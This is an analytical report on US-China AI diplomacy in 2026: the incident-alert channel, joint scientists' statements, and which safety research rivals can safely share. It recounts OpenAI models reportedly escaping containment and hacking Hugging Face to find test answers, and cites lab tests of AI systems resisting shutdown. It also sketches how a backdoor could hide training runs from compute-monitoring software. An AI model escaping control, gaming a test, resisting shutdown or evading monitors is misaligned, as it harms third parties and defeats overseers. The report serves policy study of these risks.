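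Bessent doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, and he spoke of putting American best practices and values into the guardrails and then rolling them out to the world. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials, for their part, were worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough.

### Two texts for one agreement

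On 20 September 2026 Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, were not open to negotiation. Li called the talks "not bad". China's official summary listed AI among the subjects discussed but contained no response to the proposal.

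Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the White House published a fact sheet late on the last night of the visit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes and summarises it. Xinhua published China's version the next day as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight items.

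| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergencies | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
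| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The texts match closely except on the name. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost everything, but Trump uses it for AI in general. Read literally, the American text could mean that the channel covers only machines much stronger than today's. Bessent does not seem to read it that way, because the dangers he describes come from existing models. China kept saying "AI", and in its state news agency's report of the leaders' next meeting, Trump talked about "super intelligence" and Xi about "artificial intelligence". The disagreement has done no visible harm so far, but the claim that the two governments agreed on a definition of their subject appears in only one government's text.

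Officials on each side then interpreted the deal differently. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, says the leaders agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, a promise that is not in the eight points. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, suggested little beyond conversation, writing that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control".

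### How the incident channel would work

A warning system needs rules for who sends a warning, what triggers it, who receives it and what the recipient does next. The two governments have made little of this public.

| Part of the mechanism | What officials have made public | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | One of the two governments | Which office, and whether companies must report to it first |
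| Trigger | In the American proposal, an incident that amounts to a national security event | An agreed definition, or examples of what falls below the line |
| Receiver | The other government | Which office, and whether someone is on duty at night |
| Next step | Nothing | Any duty to acknowledge the message, answer questions or hold back from retaliating |

Bessent gave the best clue about triggers when he told Axios that the New York talks had covered AI agents out of anyone's control, and terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He thought Beijing had only recently understood how powerful its own open models were. One reason he gave was an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

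In that interview, which appeared a week after both governments announced the channel, Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought China would agree. He may have recorded the interview before the announcement, or he may have meant the detailed procedure. Either way, the governments had only promised in September to set up the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what a notice would contain.

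Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that, to fill the gaps, the two sides need named contact points, a classification of incidents and an emergency procedure, so that they can establish facts and intentions in the first hours of a crisis. With those in place, a company that noticed something wrong would warn its own government. An official there would compare the event with the agreed classes and, if it was serious enough, message a counterpart on duty in the other capital. The counterpart would check the message against what network defenders in their own country were seeing, then ask questions or pass on advice.

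American and Chinese developers run their models on their own computers, so they will usually know about an accident days before any official does. A warning from one government to the other would therefore usually depend on a company reporting the accident first, but neither government has announced a role for companies.

Crisis calls between the two governments have gone unanswered before. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. The telephone worked in these cases, but Chinese leaders did not want to talk before they had decided what to say. Calls on an AI channel could also go unanswered unless the person on duty has standing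 permission to answer.

### Would OpenAI's runaway agents have triggered a warning?

The obvious test case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI admitted the break-in on 21 July, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models," wrote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that two models were involved, one of them unreleased. They had escaped their restrictions the week before and searched for information that would help them do well on an important test. Lim and Kok describe a swarm of 700 agents.

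No channel existed in July. If one had, there would have been arguments for and against sending a notice. Uncontrolled agents are one of the two dangers that Bessent named, and OpenAI itself called the event "unprecedented" and wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". But an American company's agents had broken into another American company, with no sign of harm to the country's defences, so an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment could have classed it as a domestic crime. I suspect Washington would have stayed silent, at least until OpenAI's public statement made a notice pointless.

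That would have been bad for China, whose leading developers publish their models on Hugging Face. Those developers had good reason to ask immediately whether the intruders had altered any of their files.

It would have been more dangerous if the agents had decided that the answers to their test were on ModelScope, the similar site run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American data centres with the skill of a government hacking unit. They could not have seen the motive, because an agent hunting for test answers searches directories and collects passwords much as a spy would. Chinese security officials might well have concluded that American intelligence was stealing Chinese models or tampering with them, and some would have wanted to hit back.

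A prompt notice could have given the Chinese side the time the intrusion began, the addresses and stolen passwords the agents were using, the task OpenAI had set them, and the time it expected to shut them down. If the attack stopped at the promised minute, the Chinese side would know that the sender controlled its source, but not that the attack was an accident. A state caught spying could use the same excuse, which would become more plausible as real accidents became more common. The notice would also reveal to a rival a good deal about what OpenAI's unreleased model could do, so the American government would have a reason to delay the notice or remove details from it.

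If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the attack may look Chinese. Nobody in China can see what the downloaded copy is doing, so Beijing could not use the channel to warn Washington. It could only deny responsibility afterwards, and the channel might help it do so quickly.

### Bessent's offer and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to his prepared text, as reported in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed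 that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

The part about testing goes further than anything earlier in the record. At Bletchley, Western governments discussed testing after the Chinese delegation's day was over. But an exchange of best practices is much less than a joint test. It could mean explaining how long before release a developer should test a model and who may block the release, without sharing any test questions. Bessent said only that he expected the exchange to happen, and in the same speech he warned that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

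Officials had been working towards AI cooperation since at least October, when The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that it was a possible result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

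Bessent said on American television the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be a large step beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, Bessent first applied the agreement to "any military decisions", then said in the same interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version would allow an AI system to choose targets during an operation that a general had already approved, or to fire on its own in a small clash. Being "involved" could also mean anything from choosing the target to watching a screen.

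The Chinese readout, in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes no such agreement. According to the readout, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a general wish and does not mention armies. Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", energy and farm products, according to the same readout. Until the two governments publish a common text, the military understanding rests on one official's description.

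In both September texts, the governments promised another exchange under the AI dialogue in November. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor the Chinese readout mentions a separate session, and it is not publicly clear whether one took place. The leaders may have counted their own conversation as this exchange. If so, they had little time to compare how each country tests its models, because the hour also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran.

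Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, so the leaders will divide their attention between tariffs and AI. A wider agreement on AI in Miami looks unlikely, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. Trump repeated that objection on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

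### How much the agreements are worth

Optimists argue that a warning system would require very little of the governments. Sun points out that they need only admit that both countries are vulnerable, which does not take strategic trust. Singer thinks that both want to be able to manage a crisis that crosses their borders. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, judged the New York talks a success because the two sides agreed to keep meeting, and he expects the substance to come once they trust each other more. He told Ng that they might do better to start with something easy, such as farm trade.

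Events since September give this view some support. The Commerce Department issued a new chip rule in the week of the Shenzhen meeting that affected China where it is weakest, yet Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI. The dialogue would have to survive disputes like this to be of much use in an emergency.

Some observers doubt that the agreements will change anyone's behaviour. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the alert system is easily achievable but wonders whether officials will use it well. He expects the competition to change little, because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington threaten the truce. If it fails, the talks that trade negotiators set up as part of it could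 easily fail too.

The two arguments are about separate issues, because a channel can prevent a war over an accident without slowing the race. Harjani's doubt about whether officials will use it is therefore the more serious objection, and the public record gives no reason to dismiss it. Governments that meant to rely on a warning system would name the offices that run it, agree on a few types of incident to report, and rehearse with an invented case. They could do this without revealing anything about their models, and publishing the arrangements would do them little harm.

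The Geneva talks ended within months of a change of president, and the post that had supported them was eliminated too. The dialogue that replaced them depends heavily on Bessent and He, two economic officials who are also managing a trade war, and its published terms name no permanent office that would continue it without them.

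## What have scientists from rival states produced together?

Scientists in the United States and China have jointly written far more about AI safety than their governments have. Since 2023 they have signed five joint statements on extreme risks, agreed on two lists of research priorities and contributed to several international reviews of the evidence. Russian and Iranian experts take part mainly through the United Nations, and no North Korean institution takes part. Yet at the end of 2026, none of the main bodies doing this work has the support of both the American and Chinese governments.

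### Who chooses the scientists

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the most official of these projects. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned it to review research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and which safeguards work. For the second edition, published in February 2026, 29 countries including China each nominated one adviser, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). China's nominee for the first edition was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

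The advisers send technical comments, but the independent experts who write the report decide its content. A nominee from Beijing can point out an error or a Chinese study that the writers missed, but cannot veto a sentence. The advisers' job also includes promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, which lists them. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, and the number of countries with a nominee fell from 30 to 29.

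Bengio founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist who works in China, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) describes their first meeting, held in October 2023 at an English country house with colleagues from the United States, China, Britain, Canada and continental Europe. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum now organises the meetings with local partners, and no government chooses the guests. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names the partner in Beijing as the Beijing Academy of AI, a leading Chinese research institute.

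Singapore's government hosts a larger meeting, whose participants speak as individuals. More than 100 experts from 11 countries drew up the first Singapore Consensus in April 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and a similar number from 13 countries revised it in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14, five of whom work for Chinese organisations. The other contributors include employees of Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two come from a research institute under China's industry ministry. The British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes sent staff, but the list includes nobody from an American government body.

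The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership. The Secretary-General recommended its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Two are listed under the United States, two under China, and one each under Russia and Iran. Members may work outside the country they are listed under. The Iranian member, Hoda Heidari, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

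The General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour (Euronews, 2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

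Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason. It supported the panel, but its delegate had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who he said helps to manage a leading state-owned bank. That bank, Sberbank, also develops AI. The panel's first report, published in July, listed Sberbank's GigaChat among the world's open-weight models, and the bank's annual AI conference among the places where developers and governments can talk. Both mentions are harmless, and Neznamov may have had nothing to do with them, but Ukraine was concerned about this kind of conflict of interest.

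The four bodies also have many people in common. Bengio has a leading role in all of them, and Yao, Russell and Zhang sit on the Singapore steering committee. Their texts borrow from one another too. The Singapore organisers based their draft partly on the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel took its central idea, the "evidence dilemma", from the same report. The dilemma is that governments must either act before the evidence is good or wait until it may be too late. When the Singapore contributors wrote that safety research is often an area of mutual interest, they cited a paper by Bucknall and colleagues, including Bengio. Agreement among the four documents is therefore much weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than agreement among four independent groups would be.

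### What happens when they disagree

The groups avoid many arguments by limiting what they cover. The International AI Safety Report endorses no policy, and the Singapore Consensus leaves out research on policy altogether. The General Assembly confined the UN panel to civilian uses of AI, so the panel does not discuss autonomous weapons, or chemical and biological misuse by armies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs also refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. These limits make joint work possible, but they also exclude the uses of AI that most worry the scientists' governments.

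The UN panel works by "broad consensus". In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members explain that nobody is expected to endorse every point. They had three months to write the report, and met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It still contains some pointed warnings, for example that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". The Chinese and Russian members are named at the front of the report, but readers cannot tell whether they agreed with that sentence, since members need not endorse every point. Britain had asked the members to decide how they would handle disagreements and to publish the procedure.

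In Singapore, the organisers sent their draft to everyone at the meeting and revised it through several rounds of comments, keeping the points that most people accepted. At the Dialogues, the participants draft and sign a statement over about three days, and a scientist who objects can decline to sign. The organisers also tend to invite people who already take extreme risks seriously. Their agreement shows that some people in both countries, including some of China's most respected computer scientists, take these risks seriously, but it shows little about what most AI researchers in either country think.

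### From red lines to criminals and terrorists

The Dialogues have produced the boldest texts. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants called for "red lines", things that no developer should allow an AI system to do. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises these as ruling out systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. Six months later in Venice, the scientists proposed ways to enforce the lines. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross them, and states could bar companies that broke the common standards from their markets. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for independent research on verification, the technical means of checking another party's claims. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about misalignment, in which a system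 pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

In London in April 2026, the scientists mostly discussed people who might misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded at Tsinghua University, published their full statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year, criminals and terrorists with few resources would gain some of a state's hacking abilities. They saw biological attacks as a slower danger. They asked governments to require DNA manufacturers to screen orders, so that nobody can buy the parts of a pathogen by post. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biology out of the training data, since anyone who downloads a model can remove most other safeguards.

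A common enemy makes a joint statement easier to sign. Terrorists threaten both the United States and China, and a Chinese scientist can warn about them without criticising either government. The signatories also asked for little that would expose one side to the other. They proposed that each leading country build its own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities, and that the countries share signs of attacks in progress. Most of this is coordination, and none of it requires American and Chinese testers to examine a model together.

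One proposal would have restricted Chinese companies more than American ones. The scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on a level of hacking ability above which a model must be tested and its release may be delayed. They thought this especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after publication. China leads in such models, so the Chinese scientists who signed were endorsing restrictions on their own country's industry. The statement is therefore hard to dismiss as Chinese diplomacy, though Chinese companies may not agree with it.

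Some of those companies did contribute to the Singapore Consensus, which is more technical and would require less of governments. The 2025 version covered how to assess risks, build safer systems and control them in use. In 2026 the contributors added a part on helping society withstand AI accidents and attacks, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. For open-weight models, they want researchers to deliberately retrain a model for harm before its release to see how dangerous it becomes. They also want methods that remove dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that retraining cannot restore it. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure a person can interrupt it.

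The UN panel wrote for governments that know much less about AI. It found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and its report covers jobs, schools and neglected languages as well as safety. The members found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and they cite laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. China and Russia voted in the General Assembly to appoint these experts, so the panel's evidence on loss of control, published in a UN report, may count for more in Beijing and Moscow than the same finding from an American company.

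### Who is left out

The government institutes that test AI models have an international network, and China is not in it. The network began in 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

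When the network began, China had no single government institute to invite. Since February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research bodies has presented itself abroad as China's counterpart to such an institute, but the network has not admitted the group.

This exclusion keeps China from the members' unpublished work but not from their published guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance explains how to choose a benchmark, get a model to show its full ability and keep results comparable. It is public, so testers in China can use it too. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold test material on weapons and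 hacking. Members that trust one another can exchange such material privately, and it is also what the United States would least want China to see.

China has built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Caixin Global (2026) notes that it sits outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. Eight more countries had joined by August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a European briefing on Chinese standards policy. Members include Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Neither the United States nor any European Union country is a member. Kenya is the only country in both this organisation and the network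 of institutes.

As of August the new organisation had not settled its leadership, so it is too early to judge it. Its priorities are to train people and share technology with poorer countries, to match suppliers of AI with users, and to support the UN. It lists joint research among its means and safe AI among its general aims, but neither is a priority. SESEC is unsure whether an organisation open to every state will produce real pluralism or whether its members will adopt Chinese-led standards. In the network's own field, the Chinese research institute that sent two people to the Singapore meeting invited organisations worldwide in July to pool their tests and benchmarks for large models, as Tanner and colleagues report.

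| Body | American position in 2026 | Chinese position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Government no longer backs it | Government nominates an adviser |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists attend; government has no role | Scientists attend; government has no role |
| Singapore Consensus | Companies, universities and non-profits, but no government body | Companies, universities and a state institute |
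| UN scientific panel | Government voted against; two members | Government voted in favour; two members |
| Network of government institutes | Member | Not a member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Founder and host |

The two exclusions differ. China has supported most of the bodies that would admit it and has created a new one. The Trump administration objects to UN bodies on AI regardless of who sits on them, so removing the Chinese members would probably not have won its vote. It has not stopped Americans from taking part as individuals, and it sent a White House adviser to the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July. But American scientists in these groups can no longer count on their government to act on what they write.

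### How much research do they do together?

These bodies review and recommend research, but the research itself appears in ordinary co-authored papers. The best count of those papers is still by Bucknall and colleagues, who took AI safety papers with at least one author at an American organisation and recorded which other countries' organisations appeared on them. They found that, from 2017, China appeared more often than any other foreign partner.

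These figures are based on authors' employers, so a Chinese citizen at Berkeley counts as American. A paper by authors in Berkeley, Beijing and Oxford counts once for China and once for Britain, so the countries' shares overlap. A co-author who ran one experiment counts as much as one who spent three years on a project.

The end date is a bigger problem, because the last complete year is 2022, before most of today's AI safety research existed. ChatGPT came out that November, and AI safety has since grown from a small academic field into a large one, with much of the work inside companies that publish selectively. American controls on advanced chips also date from late 2022. Joint work may have grown with the field or shrunk as relations got worse, so the count does not show whether American and Chinese scientists cooperate closely on AI safety today.

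### Has any of it changed anything?

International panels have published reviews of research as well as statements. The UN panel's first report cites 386 sources and gives a small country's ministry a summary that neither Washington nor Beijing wrote. But critics who complain that the panels produce only statements are right about joint research. None of the four bodies that include Chinese experts has published an experiment, dataset or safety tool that scientists from rival states produced together. Governments do their closest technical work with allies, as when the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3.

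The organisers want governments and developers to behave differently, but there is little evidence that they have. No documented case has been found in which a law, a technical standard or a company's safety policy took its wording from one of these joint texts. Apparent cases of influence tend to have another explanation. In April 2026 the scientists in London called for legally required testing before release. On 2 June Trump signed an order under which developers can give the US government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. But the order is voluntary and rules out any licence requirement, so it lacks the legal force that the scientists thought essential. A simpler explanation for the order is Anthropic's account of Mythos and the model's skill at finding software flaws, which the company published on 7 April, ten days before the London meeting.

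In September, Bessent listed runaway agents and terrorists armed with AI as dangers. His list reads like a summary of the London statement, but he could have got all of it from his own officials, so the same difficulty arises here.

Companies have probably influenced these texts more than the texts have influenced companies. The ten principles for AI agents draw on what leading developers told the writers about their existing practices, and some of the principles, such as giving a program only the access it needs, are decades-old rules of computer security. Writing them down may still help a smaller company that has no safety team. But a research agenda cannot give developers stronger reasons to use safety methods. The contributors in Singapore themselves observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without such reasons.

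The meetings may also influence policy through personal contact. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who sits on the Singapore steering committee, has chaired a committee of experts that advises the Chinese government on AI. He could persuade an official in conversation without any regulation citing the Singapore Consensus. The meetings therefore shouldn't be called a failure just because no document shows their influence. But the possibility of undocumented influence is a weak argument for funding them, because it would apply just as well to meetings that achieved nothing.

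The campaign for red lines is a clearer test because it has a deadline. In September 2025 Nobel laureates and AI developers joined many of the Beijing signatories in a wider appeal, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports. Zhang and Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, both signed. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. With less than four weeks left, no such agreement exists. The closest the United States and China have come is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, issued ten months before the appeal.

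## Which safety research can be shared without helping or exposing the wrong side?

The bodies that bring together scientists from rival states have produced statements and reviews but no experiments. An experiment can reveal much more than a statement, and how much it reveals depends on the subject. Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers at Western universities, think tanks and non-profits, judged how risky it would be to work with a rival on each of four areas of safety research. They concluded that methods of checking claims about AI systems and written rules for good practice are easier to share than computing infrastructure or tests of what models can do.

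### How joint research can backfire

Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. The method taught chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow instructions. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model with more than 100 times as many parameters.

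Safety work can also create a capability externality without making any model smarter, because it makes a system fit to use. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, and calls progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". A tool that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files would let a bank or an army use agents it had previously considered too risky.

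A leading state may worry less about progress in general than about progress that mainly benefits its rival. Testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's full ability. One early technique, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved performance on many tasks. Researchers published it, so everyone benefited. If they had shared it only with a foreign partner during a joint test, the partner could have used it to improve its own models, including on tasks unrelated to safety.

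Joint work can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know how engineers defend the grid. The questions in a test of weapons knowledge reveal which pathogens a government's specialists fear. Even the choice of topics for a meeting can reveal information. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a guide to what experts from rival countries can safely discuss, points out that if a developer mentions it has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may infer that its newest model has that ability. They may report this to their government even if it is wrong.

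Finally, a hostile partner can use the project to do damage. Suppose American and Chinese engineers jointly write software that records how much computing power a data centre uses for training. One of them adds a few lines that stop the count whenever a job has a certain harmless-looking name. The software passes every ordinary test, and the engineer's government can now train a model it promised not to. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing such code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. That would make a backdoor like this harder to hide, though skilled programmers have sometimes missed serious flaws in public code for years.

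### Four areas against four risks

Bucknall and colleagues chose areas in which governments or scientists had already proposed or begun cooperation. Verification research looks for ways to check another party's claims. Protocols are written procedures, such as a rule on what a developer must do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Infrastructure means the shared software and computers that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of the models. The table gives the ratings.

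| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

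Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. American and Chinese officials could agree on what counts as an AI incident, a definition their new warning channel still lacks, without either side learning anything about the other's models. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have used standards bodies to promote rules that suit their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations pushed through a UN agency, but they consider such abuse the exception.

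Verification is also a good candidate for sharing, because the parties can limit what each learns by deciding beforehand which claims to check. It is harder to limit how a partner uses shared infrastructure. A computing cluster bought for safety experiments can just as well train a cyberweapon, although a partner who shares the machines is more likely to notice. Software for running tests is much safer to share than the machines. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot put questions to a model and record its answers, and neither has to contain dangerous questions.

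Evaluations get their worst rating for exposing information, because a good weapons test contains a lot of specialist knowledge. Test scores can also help someone who wants to build a dangerous system, by showing whether each change made the model better at the dangerous task.

No area gets a rating worse than "moderate", and Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals need not avoid the two harder areas. The differences within an area are probably larger than those between areas. A joint test of how well models answer medical questions in Swahili would expose almost nothing, while a protocol on guarding military AI systems could expose a great deal. The ratings are also more lenient for protocols than for evaluations. Protocols get "minimal" for exposure on the assumption that the parties would avoid sensitive subjects. Testers could avoid them too, for instance by measuring only how often models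 make things up, but the rating for evaluations includes the weapons tests. The gap would be smaller if both ratings rested on the same assumption.

### Checking claims as a research subject

An evaluator might try to discover what data a model was trained on, while a verifier checks a developer's claim to have used a particular dataset. Researchers are working on similar checks for other claims, such as that a training run stayed within a certain limit on computing power, that an auditor's reported results are genuine, or that an AI system produced a given picture. Some hope to prove mathematically that a system will behave as specified, but Bucknall and colleagues consider these methods badly underdeveloped for language models.

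Joint work has an unusual advantage in verification research, because a government is more likely to trust a checking device that its own engineers helped to design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have proposed many mechanisms but have seldom worked out how to combine them so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Many practical questions about installing and running these mechanisms have also received little study.

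Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet. They remain hopeful because physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often be used instead. But an inspector who walks through a data centre sees which chips it contains, how they are connected and what guards them, whereas a cryptographic proof could confirm how much computing a developer used without revealing anything else. Until the technology improves, verification research will be easier to share than to use, and governments may refuse to let inspectors in.

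Other proposals would put the check in the chips themselves or in a device attached to them. Designing the check might require detailed knowledge of the chips, the area where the American lead over China is largest. An attached device that works with any chip, which Bucknall and colleagues mention as one type of proposal, would reveal less. It looks like the better starting point for an American and a Chinese laboratory, since each could build its own version and try to break the other's without revealing how its own processors work.

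### Alignment, interpretability and stolen parameters

The four areas leave out much of the work AI safety researchers do, including alignment training, which tries to give models the aims their developers intend. Alignment training is probably the hardest to share, because a method that makes a model do what its operators want is useful to them whatever their goals. Guest and Williams list techniques for improving human feedback among those that make AI both safer and more capable, and they leave open how to weigh the two effects.

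Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, looks safer because it aims at understanding. But Guest and Williams note that work with a safety motive seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts. That is only one example, and much interpretability research is already public and uses open-weight models that anyone can examine. American and Chinese researchers who studied deception in such a model together would share little that isn't already published. Studying an unreleased American model together would probably require revealing how its developer built it.

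For experts who want to discuss technical work at a track 2 meeting, Guest and Williams recommend three subjects that they expect to add little to what AI can do:

- multi-agent safety, which tries to prevent harm when several AI systems interact, as when trading programs contributed to the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010
- power aversion, which tries to stop a system from gathering money or influence that its task does not require
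- anomaly detection, which raises an alarm when a system behaves strangely or receives an input unlike anything in its training

These were good choices in May 2024, but the growth of AI agents has weakened the case for some of them. Companies now want many agents to work together without interfering with one another, so a method that prevents harmful interactions may also make the agents more productive as a group. Customers who are cautious about buying an agent could be more willing if it came with an alarm that detects strange behaviour. The case for power aversion has weakened least, because a system that avoids acquiring influence is less useful for some purposes.

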